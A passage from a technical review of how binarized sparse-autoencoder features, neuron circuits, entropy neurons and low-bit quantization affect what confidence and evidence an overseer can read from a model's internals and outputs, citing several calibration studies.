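| Strength above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

The feature's activation strength is clearly evidence of whether a token is Arabic. With the feature binarized at zero, an overseer would see the same "on" for tokens that are Arabic a quarter of the time and for tokens that almost always are. The best single probability to assign to "on" would be 81%. Raising the threshold to 5 would make an "on" token almost certain to be Arabic, but all the Arabic tokens with weaker activations would then be "off".

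This is one feature in a single-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues picked it because it was easy to analyse. The equivalent feature in a second model, trained from a different random seed, was more specific at low activation strengths, so what weak activations indicate may vary between training runs. The feature being off also doesn't rule out Arabic, because it did not activate on several examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature did.

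In the one-layer model, a feature's strength also determines how much it affects the next-token prediction. The effect is proportional to strength, apart from a rescaling step. The weak firings, three quarters of which are wrong, therefore have little effect. Binarizing at zero would give them the same effect as the strong ones.

In other features, different strengths indicate different concepts, as in the neuron that responded to dogs at low activations and snow at high ones. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They took the 80 features with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In one sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma, all four shared about 18% of these features, compared with about 38% of the model's own neurons. But a shared feature may still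 separate the concepts by its strength. Suppose one fires at around 50 for sports news and around 90 for business news, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. A reading of 50 is then overwhelming evidence for sports and a reading of 90 for business, but knowing only that the feature is on doesn't distinguish them.

To convert strength into a probability, Fereidouni and colleagues compare how common a reading x is under each concept:

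$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_m p(x \mid c_m)}$$

where c_i is the concept of interest and the sum runs over all the concepts in the dataset. The formula treats the concepts as equally common in advance. That suits their purpose, which is to suppress one concept without disturbing the others, but it wouldn't suit a monitor looking for something rare. Applied to the Arabic feature with the two options "Arabic" and "not Arabic", it would turn a barely active reading into a probability of 99.6%, when the true figure is 25%.

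They then used π to weaken features in proportion to how typical their readings were of the unwanted concept. This worked better on autoencoder features than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while switching features off completely worked better on the autoencoder in only 19. Gentler suppression, rather than the use of exact strengths, may explain most of the difference, because a third method that weakens each feature by a fixed factor, whatever its reading, worked better on the autoencoder in all 40.

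### Sparse coders with on/off features

Making features binary does not guarantee that each has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four situations, A to D, each equally common and each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other situations, for an average log loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The model is perfectly calibrated either way, since it gives each candidate token its true probability, but someone who sees the two-meaning neuron fire can't tell A from B. Sparse autoencoders usually learn from squared error, so this argument may not apply to them.

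Quirke and colleagues put on/off features into sparse autoencoders and transcoders directly, by adding one step after the TopK rule:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\big] + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Binarise is a step function at zero, so each active feature always adds the same vector. Training uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the step function's slope with that of a sigmoid.

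Under the TopK rule, whether a feature is on depends on how its pre-activation ranks against the others at the same token. With k = 32, a feature with a pre-activation of 2 is on only if fewer than 32 others are higher, so the cutoff varies from token to token. A graded TopK coder has the same varying cutoff, but overseers can see the strength of each feature that passes it. In the binary version they see only that the feature is on, which doesn't imply that the evidence exceeded any fixed level.

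Most of the experiments used a language model with 135 million parameters, three random starts and several values of k. The researchers first replaced a component's output with the coder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Predictions worsened more with binary coders than with graded ones, as one would expect if the discarded strengths carried something the model uses.

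They scored interpretability automatically. One language model reads examples of a feature firing and writes a short explanation. In the "fuzzing" test, it then has to judge from the explanation whether a highlighted token really activated the feature. In the "detection" test, it judges whether a whole passage contains an activation. The result is an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

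where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. On the 135M model, binary transcoders matched or beat graded ones at every layer and every k in the fuzzing test when each feature counted equally. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fire, the binary ones were often worse.

A few features that fire very often can cause such a reversal. If 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens with an F1 of 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens with an F1 of 0.5, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57. The binary coders did contain such features. The most active fired on more than half of tokens in no recognisable pattern, whereas no graded feature in the same layer fired on more than 10%.

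A run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters came out differently:

| Score on the 1.7B model | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing F1, features count equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing F1, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection F1, features count equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection F1, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 |

On the larger model, the binary features score better on every measure, even after weighting. But this result comes from a single random start, and the researchers also trained the larger model's coders with a different optimiser, so it doesn't establish that larger models suit binary features. The results on the smaller model come from three random starts and deserve more weight for now. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary coders for most purposes.

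High scores also overstate how far an overseer can trust an "off" reading. One binary feature, explained as firing on "search" and related words, had perfect scores but stayed off at several ordinary uses of "search". The test missed this because its negative examples were random passages, few of which mention searching.

### Where the discarded information goes

Quirke and colleagues suggest that binarization moves the uninterpretable information once held in the low strengths into the busy features, rather than removing it. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by checking whether the busy features predict the strengths in a graded coder.

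A coder that loses the strengths of its 32 active features but still has to reconstruct the same values could plausibly compensate by using features that fire often. An on/off feature that fires on half of tokens can carry one bit per token, the most that any on/off unit can. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens carries at most 0.011 bits per token, so one frequent feature can carry as much information as nearly 90 rare ones. The frequent features might also serve some other purpose, such as correcting the overall size of the reconstruction.

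The busy features can't be ignored, whatever they represent. The researchers sorted a binary transcoder's features by interpretability, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and removed one group at a time. Removing a group raised the model's loss by the same amount in nearly every case. Only the two groups near the top of the interpretability scale caused a larger increase. An overseer who read only the features with clear explanations would therefore miss a good deal of what the model uses.

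The evidence on whether on/off features help a classifier is harder to read, because the paper contradicts itself. In *sparse probing*, researchers train a classifier on a small number of features to recognise a given concept. According to the text, binary transcoders did worse than graded ones at first and better after fine-tuning, in which both learned to keep the language model's predictions close to the original. The table of results has the binary ones ahead at three of four layers both times:

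| Layer | Graded | Binary | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

If the table is right, binary features averaged 69.0 before fine-tuning and graded features 67.3, and fine-tuning changed little. Either way, some binary features support a classifier at least as well as graded ones.

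### Strength estimated from rarity

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses on/off features, but its training discourages features that fire often. Each feature incurs a penalty proportional to −q log₂ q, where q is the share of tokens in a batch on which it fires. The penalty for a feature that fires on half of tokens is 50 times that for one that fires on 0.1%. Training also penalises features that tend to fire together. The resulting autoencoder has no long tail of features that fire often, so such features are not an unavoidable result of binarization.

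The method has its own drawbacks. Cho and colleagues compared it with several graded autoencoders at five layers of two Llama models. It produced the most active features at four of the five layers, but a language model rated its features less interpretable on average than the TopK autoencoder's at all five, by 0.02 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to complex features that are hard to put into words. Its reconstruction error was also higher than the TopK version's at every layer. Because the autoencoders also differ in their training objectives, none of these gaps measures the effect of binarization alone.

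The procedure for interpreting features needs to know which ones are strongest at each token, and 0s and 1s don't provide that. Cho and colleagues therefore compute a substitute called *burstiness*,

$$\beta = \log_2 |b - q|$$

where b is the feature's current value, 0 or 1, and q is its average firing rate. The further the value is from the average, the higher the burstiness:

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
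|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −10.0 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −6.6 |
| 40% | −0.74 | −1.3 |
| 90% | −3.3 | −0.15 |

This is a sensible way to decide which features are worth noticing at a token, since a rare firing is more informative than a common one. But burstiness doesn't measure confidence, because it depends only on the feature's firing rate and whether it fired. Every firing of a given feature therefore gets the same value. If an attack detector fires on 1% of requests, the Equifax question and the malware order both get −0.01, although their pre-activations were 0.2 and 6.

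Burstiness can even fall when the probability of danger rises. If a wave of attacks raises the detector's firing rate from 1% to 30%, each firing is more likely to be a real attack because attacks are more common, but its burstiness falls to −0.51.

A better way to recover gradation is to give each feature more bits. Cho and colleagues tried this by reading groups of on/off units as binary numbers, so that two units give four levels and four units give 16. They kept the number of decoded features the same, which means that the total number of on/off units grew:

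| On/off units per feature | Levels | Reconstruction error | Active features | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Three quarters of the improvement in reconstruction came from the second unit. That fits the theory of staggered thresholds, in which the first few extra units help most. The fall in active features fits the researchers' guess that a one-bit autoencoder splits a continuous property, such as a colour, into several on/off features, and that extra bits merge these features again. An overseer of the one-bit version would need to know which features belong together before they could read off the colour.

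### A circuit that counts brackets

Sparse autoencoders only approximate a model, so a graded strength lost by binarizing their features may have been an artefact of the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by binarizing the internal values of the language models themselves. They worked with small circuits they had found in models whose weights were mostly zero, and replaced each value in a circuit with the nearer of two learned levels.

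The two levels don't have to be 0 and 1. Using other levels doesn't change how much information a value can carry, but it means the later weights don't have to adapt. To choose starting levels, the researchers tried cutoffs at a quarter, a half and three quarters of each value's observed range. Training then gradually turned the graded value into a step.

They measured how much binarization raised the circuits' loss on simple Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The results were very noisy. Larger models tended to binarize better when the number of nonzero weights was held constant, and so did models with more nonzero weights when overall size was held constant. However, fewer nonzero weights give smaller circuits, which are otherwise easier to understand. Perhaps larger circuits can divide a graded quantity among more nodes.

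The right answer in these tasks is never in doubt, so a good result doesn't show that on/off values can carry uncertainty. The same is true of the regular languages that recurrent networks learned.

In the circuit that counts brackets, one of the values that resisted binarization has a clear meaning. The task is to decide whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit works in three steps:

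1. Each opening bracket switches on a detector at its own position.
2. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages the detector over all the text so far. It writes the average to a single internal value, channel 1249, which serves as the depth of nesting.
3. A second attention head compares the depth with a cutoff and calls for two closing brackets if the depth is above it.

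Simplified numbers show what channel 1249 contains. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cutoff is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| List within a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long list within a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
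| Simple list after a stray bracket in a comment | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

The strength is a count divided by the length of the text, not a degree of belief, so a reading of 0.20 doesn't mean that the model is twice as sure of being in a list as at 0.10. A person can understand this value completely, but two levels can't represent it, because the cutoff at 0.15 that this task needs merges "no list" with "simple list".

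Gao and colleagues used this understanding to predict both kinds of error in the table, and found them in the full model as well as in the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. These errors closely tracked the strength of channel 1249, with the model failing to add the second bracket as the average fell.

So the graded value could have served as a warning even though it isn't a probability. A monitor that reads channel 1249 can flag a value of 0.14 as a close call. After the second attention head applies its cutoff, 0.14 looks much the same as 0.05. The stray bracket, however, produces an ordinary reading of 0.20, with no sign of trouble before or after the cutoff.

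### Neurons that regulate output confidence

None of these studies of on/off features measured calibration. The closest result, the Arabic feature's rise from 25% to 98%, comes from a graded autoencoder. Gao and colleagues mention that their circuits were often poorly calibrated after they removed all the other nodes, and that they rescaled the outputs to compensate. But they give no figures, and the remark is about removing nodes, not binarizing them.

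Research on a different group of neurons comes closer to the question of output calibration. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how *entropy neurons* in a model's last layer change its confidence while hardly affecting which token it ranks first. A language model ends by multiplying its internal values by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Just before this, a step called LayerNorm divides the internal values by their overall size. Split those values into a part **u** that the matrix uses and a part **v** that it practically ignores. Leaving out minor details, the logits are then proportional to

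$$\frac{W\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt{|\mathbf{u}|^2 + |\mathbf{v}|^2}}$$

An entropy neuron adds to **v**. This has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it increases the denominator, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. For example, if |**u**| = 1 and the neuron raises |**v**| from 0 to √3, the logits halve. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

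For these neurons, greater strength therefore means less confidence. An on/off version of one neuron would allow only two settings of the denominator, with or without the extra size. Several such neurons with different weights could allow more. The researchers examined six in GPT-2 Small, but no one in these studies tested the effect of binarizing them.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, which makes the model very sure of what comes next. One entropy neuron became more active during the copy. When the researchers replaced any activation above the neuron's first-pass average with that average, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions and reduced the penalty for confident mistakes, much like a hedge. Because its activation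 varies with the text, it can hedge more in some places than in others.

They found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also identified *token frequency neurons*, which push predictions towards or away from each token's general frequency, a reasonable default when a model has little other information. They measured entropy and loss, but a change in entropy shows only that the model's confidence changed, not that it became more accurate.

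Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did measure calibration. They replaced the division in LayerNorm with division by a constant in GPT-2 models and retrained them briefly. This should disable entropy neurons, since a constant denominator doesn't respond to **v**. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its average value raised the loss before the change but had no effect afterwards. The average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 implies 0.019.

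Removing LayerNorm made the model more overconfident, but the entropy neurons may account for only part of the increase. Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes because the increase was so large, and removing LayerNorm affects every layer. Retraining also weakened the entropy neurons in a control model that kept its LayerNorm.

Treating an entropy neuron's activation as a measure of uncertainty would also be risky. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on early evidence that components which copy repeated text also activate these neurons, and examines whether the neurons help regulate copying. If they do, a high activation might indicate repetition as much as uncertainty. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy neurons as adjusting the final output, separately from how a model assesses its own answer.

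That paper also borrows neuroscience's distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. On a *first-order* account, confidence is read from the same signal that drives the decision, so a step function that keeps only the decision erases the confidence. On a *second-order* account, confidence draws on partly separate signals, which could survive the step. An overseer who knew which account fits a given model would know whether to look for the lost doubt elsewhere in the network or to record the signal before the threshold.

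*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence that models state in words, and traced much of the inflation in that confidence to a small set of components. Replacing those components' values with their averages reduced a Llama model's ECE by 96.9% on the PopQA question set but by only 3.1% on MMLU. Subtracting only the direction associated with overconfidence worked more consistently. This left in place the rest of each component's value, which varies from question to question.

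## Models run at low numerical precision

People who run a language model on their own computer usually run a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Researchers have measured the calibration of quantized models much more often than that of networks with on/off units. How much those measurements apply to on/off units depends on which numbers quantization rounds.

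### Rounding weights and rounding activations

The simplest method rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. For a group of weights between w_min and w_max, and b bits per weight, Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, convert each weight w to a whole number

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

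and read it back as w_min + sq. With 4 bits the grid has 16 points, and with 1 bit it has two.

Suppose a detector has four weights, the Equifax question gives it the inputs 1, 10, 5 and 1, and the malware order gives it 0, 0, 5 and 6. Rounding the weights changes the two pre-activations as follows:

| Bits per weight | Weights | Equifax question | Malware order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | −0.60, −0.07, 0.12, 0.90 | 0.20 | 6.00 |
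| 8 | −0.60, −0.071, 0.118, 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.99 |
| 4 | −0.60, −0.10, 0.10, 0.90 | −0.20 | 5.90 |
| 2 | −0.60, −0.10, −0.10, 0.90 | −1.20 | 4.90 |
| 1 | −0.60, −0.60, −0.60, 0.90 | −8.70 | 2.40 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the sign of the sum for the Equifax question but barely affects the sum for the malware order. Even with 1-bit weights, both sums are still graded, and a monitor can easily tell them apart. Rounding the weights adds error to a sum but doesn't restrict it to a few values.

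Rounding the activations does restrict them. If a computer stores a sigmoid's output on a 4-bit grid from 0 to 1, the points are 1/15 apart, and every output above 0.967 becomes 1. This erases the differences between pre-activations above about 3.4, although the output for the Equifax question is still stored as 0.53. With one bit, which is binarization, the outputs for both requests become 1. Only activations with very few bits therefore resemble saturated neurons. With rectified linear units, rounding can instead erase weak evidence. On a 4-bit grid from 0 to 15, a pre-activation of 6 stays 6, but 0.2 becomes 0.

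The timing of the rounding also matters. *Post-training quantization* rounds a finished network, often using a small sample of inputs to choose the grids. GPTQ, a common method for language models, rounds the weights one layer at a time and uses sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original. *Quantization-aware training* simulates the rounding during training, usually in a short final stage, so that the weights can adapt to it. It relies on the straight-through estimator, as does the training of many binary networks.

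### Image networks

Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, measured calibration in three networks designed for phones: ShuffleNetv2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne. They trained each on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and on PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue in nine classes). They then rounded the trained networks to 8-bit weights and activations, to 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and to 4-bit weights and activations.

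The expected calibration error (ECE) and the error rate tended to rise as precision fell. GhostNet-VGG degraded least. MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three on CIFAR-100 at full precision, but its quantized versions were very poorly calibrated. With 4-bit activations, all three networks had very high error rates and very poor calibration. ShuffleNetv2 and MobileOne, the phone networks that degraded most with 4-bit weights, share a type of layer in which rounding errors are known to build up, so a network's design matters as well as the number of bits.

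Kuang and Wong tried to repair the probabilities with *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's logits by one number T before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its top answer. T = 2 halves the logits, much as an entropy neuron can. Temperature scaling worked well for most of the CIFAR-100 networks, but it failed for MobileOne with 4-bit weights, and all the networks with 4-bit activations still had large gaps between confidence and accuracy. These failures are a little surprising, because a large enough T can lower confidence on 100 classes to 1%. The method used to fit T may have contributed. Even a perfect fit could not have recovered the answers that rounding had changed.

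A network can stay accurate after rounding partly because it is overconfident. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) kept activations at 8 bits and reduced the weights of several image networks from 8 bits to 4. Low-confidence predictions changed first, since a small error is enough to reorder two classes with similar logits. Many predictions changed, but the error rate rose only slightly because many of them were already wrong.

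Suppose rounding changes 100 predictions that each had a confidence of about 0.4. About 40 of these were right if the network is calibrated, but perhaps only 20 if it is overconfident, so rounding can make at most 40 correct answers wrong in the first case and 20 in the second. Consistent with this, Xia and colleagues found that as rounding began to change more confident predictions, errors rose faster in a fairly well-calibrated ImageNet network than in a very overconfident CIFAR-100 one. The two networks also differed in design and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overconfidence. Still, an engineer who chooses networks by how little accuracy they lose to rounding might end up favouring overconfident ones.

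Ferianc and colleagues got better results with Bayesian networks, which average their predictions over many runs or sets of weights, in this case 20. They let the networks adapt to rounding during the 10 final passes through the training data. With 8-bit weights and 7-bit activations, they found no significant loss in accuracy or in the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Reducing the precision of the activations did more damage than reducing the precision of the weights. On CIFAR-10, every network collapsed with activations of 4 bits or fewer, or with weights of 3 bits or fewer.

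As precision dropped, the Bayesian networks made more errors but also became less confident, so their ECE fell. Ferianc and colleagues count this in favour of quantization. But on handwritten digits, one type of network became completely uncertain about every image once its activations had only 3 bits. Such a network can be well calibrated but useless, like the classifier that outputs 0.5 for every dog and cat.

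Networks trained from the start with one-bit weights and activations can classify CIFAR-10 images fairly accurately, so the collapse at 4-bit activations doesn't mean that a network needs more than 16 levels per unit. The networks that collapsed had learned with graded values and had little or no time to adapt to lower precision.

### Language models with 4-bit weights

An early study of language models is Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* They used GPTQ to round the weights of models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families to 4 bits, leaving the activations alone. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right continuation of a text, the models with about 7 billion parameters gave these results:

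| Model | Accuracy before rounding | Confidence in chosen answer, before → after | Probability of true answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.5% | 96.3% → 96.3% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT | 50.5% | 96.5% → 96.5% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral | 61.3% | 96.9% → 96.9% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA | 56.9% | 96.8% → 96.5% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

The probability of the true answer fell significantly in all four models. Proskurina and colleagues describe this as a loss of confidence in true labels, but the models probably chose the wrong answer more often, with about as much confidence as before. A model that puts 96% on whatever it chooses gives the true answer a high probability when it is right and very little when it is wrong, so the average should be close to its accuracy. Before rounding, the two were almost the same.

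Calibration error usually rose at low precision, but not always. LLaMA's error on HellaSwag rose from 0.378 to 0.419, while the smallest OPT model's error on a set of yes/no questions fell from 0.301 to 0.266.

Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence shifted most on questions where the original BLOOM and OPT models had been unsure. This is partly arithmetic, because even if rounding disturbed all the logits equally, probabilities would change most in the doubtful cases. For example, adding 0.2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, but raises 0.96 only to 0.967.

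Later work found mostly small effects. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions on five tasks. Calibration worsened or stayed the same in two Qwen models, tended to improve in Mistral-7B, and varied by task in Llama-2-7B at 4 bits. They conclude that they saw nothing that should discourage people from using quantization. However, one of the larger effects was on detecting toxic comments, a task much like an overseer's, where 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 14% and its average confidence by 13%.

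In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine datasets. Across four standard methods of producing 4-bit weights, accuracy was worse than at full precision in 76% to 85% of the combinations, but ECE was worse in only 58% to 67%. A smaller study could therefore easily find little change in calibration, or an improvement, which helps to explain the mixed results.

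Yang and colleagues also compared the models' confidence when they were right with their confidence when they were wrong. These are averages over six multiple-choice datasets:

| Weights | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72.3% | 0.842 | 0.707 | 0.135 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, random questions as sample text | 68.8% | 0.806 | 0.682 | 0.125 |
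| 4-bit NF4, another rounding method | 69.5% | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.125 |

The GPTQ models were less accurate than at full precision, and their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. Checking only average overconfidence would have missed both declines, because the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 0.08, about the same as at full precision.

### Stable averages and changed answers

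Many individual answers can change while accuracy and ECE stay almost the same. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports the calibration of two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions:

| Bits per weight | 0.6B: confidence | Accuracy | ECE | 1.7B: confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.183 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.240 |
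| 6 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.167 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.332 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.514 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.351 |

The smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) at 16 bits was 0.182, so rounding to as few as 6 bits did no visible harm to its calibration. But Khan and T tested the same two models on 8,398 questions and found that 15.8% of the smaller model's answers differed between the 6-bit and 8-bit copies, although its accuracy was similar, at 49.8% and 49.5%. In the larger model, 9.8% of the answers differed, with almost no change in accuracy. A few of these changes are noise, since the smaller model's 8-bit copy also disagreed with the 16-bit original on 5% of questions.

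At 4 bits the smaller model was as confident as before but right only 35% of the time. Its confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC fell from 0.68 at 8 bits to 0.56 at 4 bits and 0.50 at 3 bits, which is no better than chance, so at 3 bits an overseer could not use the model's confidence to choose which answers to check.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains why close decisions are the ones that change. A model's top choice for the next token changes if rounding shifts the gap between the two highest logits by more than the size of the gap, in the direction that closes it. For small errors,

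$$\text{share of choices that change} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\overline{|\Delta g|}$$

where ρ(0) is the density of gaps near zero and the last factor is the average size of the shift among fairly close choices. The half is there because only about half of the shifts close the gap. If 2% of tokens have a gap below 0.1, the density is about 0.2, and an average shift of 0.1 changes about 1% of choices.

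Felicio tested 802 altered copies of 19 models. The share of changed choices closely matched the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the token probabilities. This held for rounded weights, deleted weights and random noise, so the match isn't specific to rounding. It also held for rounding the activations that a model stores about earlier tokens. With 2-bit weights, between 94% and 100% of choices changed, so little of the original model's behavior remained to calibrate.

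Whether the pattern of reliability across subjects survives rounding depends on how one measures it. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions with 16-bit weights and in a common format that uses about five bits per weight. The table gives the AUROC of the model's confidence in each subject and the *M-ratio*, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong with what one would expect from the model's performance on the questions themselves:

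| Subject | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.35 | 1.44 |

The subjects' AUROC ranking is the same in both formats, but their M-ratio ranking changes completely. Cacioli traces the difference to the M-ratio's denominator, a measure of performance that was low here and moved in different directions for different subjects. A low denominator makes the ratio unstable, so the change in ranking may be largely noise. The stable AUROC ranking isn't strong evidence either, because two rankings of four subjects match by chance one time in 24, and at 16 bits History and Geography differ by only 0.004. The model also drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, which would shift these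 figures slightly even without rounding.

### Repairing calibration after rounding

Average overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Khan and T fitted a logistic curve on half of their questions to convert the entropy of the 8-bit model's answer into a probability of error. On the other half, this lowered the smaller model's ECE from 0.181 to 0.032. The same method left the larger model's ECE at 0.073, but a curve that also used the top probability and the gap between the top two probabilities lowered it to 0.021.

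Temperature scaling also works well on average. Yang and colleagues fitted one temperature for each model and dataset. On the six multiple-choice datasets, the ECE of NF4 models was 0.015 above that of the full-precision models before scaling and 0.050 below it afterward. The full-precision models were not scaled, so the lower ECE doesn't mean that the rounded models have better information. Scaling left every answer unchanged, including those that rounding had made wrong.

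A fixed correction for the number of bits is cruder. *BitCal-TTS* (2026), a method for deciding when a reasoning model has thought long enough, multiplies a confidence score by 0.85 if the model's weights have 4 bits or fewer. The score combines several signals, so it isn't directly comparable with a top probability. But applying the same factor to the 4-bit Qwen3 models above would lower their average confidence to 0.58 and 0.77, still far above their accuracies of 0.35 and 0.62. The right correction varies too much between models to depend on the number of bits alone.

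Averaging over several orders of the answer options can improve a model's answers as well as its probabilities. *Bits or permutations?* reports that this reduced the smaller model's ECE at 4 bits from 0.332 to 0.087 and raised its accuracy from 35% to 48%. Each extra order requires another run of the model.

Engineers can also try to protect cases where the model is uncertain before rounding it. Yang and colleagues took three quarters of GPTQ's sample text from questions on which the full-precision model had been most uncertain. When asked whether a passage contained the answer to a question, the rounded models agreed with the originals 85% of the time, compared with 74% when the sample was ordinary Wikipedia text. One very small Llama model lowered the average, and without it agreement reached 94% when the sample included the uncertain questions. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, however,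 the same method preserved 82% of the original answers, while NF4 preserved 86%. The best sample therefore depends on which decisions an overseer most needs to preserve.

An overseer should set any confidence threshold using the rounded model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that uses labelled examples to decide which questions a model may answer, so that its error risk stays below 10%. The method kept Qwen, Llama and Gemma models below that limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits because it was refitted at each precision. Accuracy fell by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points from 16 bits to 4. The share of questions the models could answer was more sensitive to precision, particularly for Gemma. Refitting can therefore control errors even when confidence has become less informative, but the model then has to refer more questions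 to someone else.

### How far this applies to on/off neurons

Low-bit weights don't seem to force neurons into fixed states. Singh and Sajjad counted "dead" neurons, whose activation stayed at or near zero for every input in a dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% were dead with 16-bit weights and 23.43% with 4-bit weights, and the other models changed just as little. This check would miss neurons stuck at a high value. But the result is consistent with the four-weight detector, whose sums stayed graded at every precision.

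The good calibration of many 4-bit language models is therefore weak evidence that on/off neurons are harmless. None of these studies measures calibration in a language model whose activations all have very few bits, or in one trained with one-bit or three-level weights. The poor results at 4-bit activations in image networks are also weak evidence that on/off neurons are harmful, since those networks had little chance to adapt. The vulnerability of close cases probably does carry over, because any conversion that disturbs pre-activations, including one that pushes neurons towards 0 and 1, will most easily change decisions that were nearly tied. Anyone who converts a network should compare its answers with the original's case by case, starting with the cases where the original was unsure.

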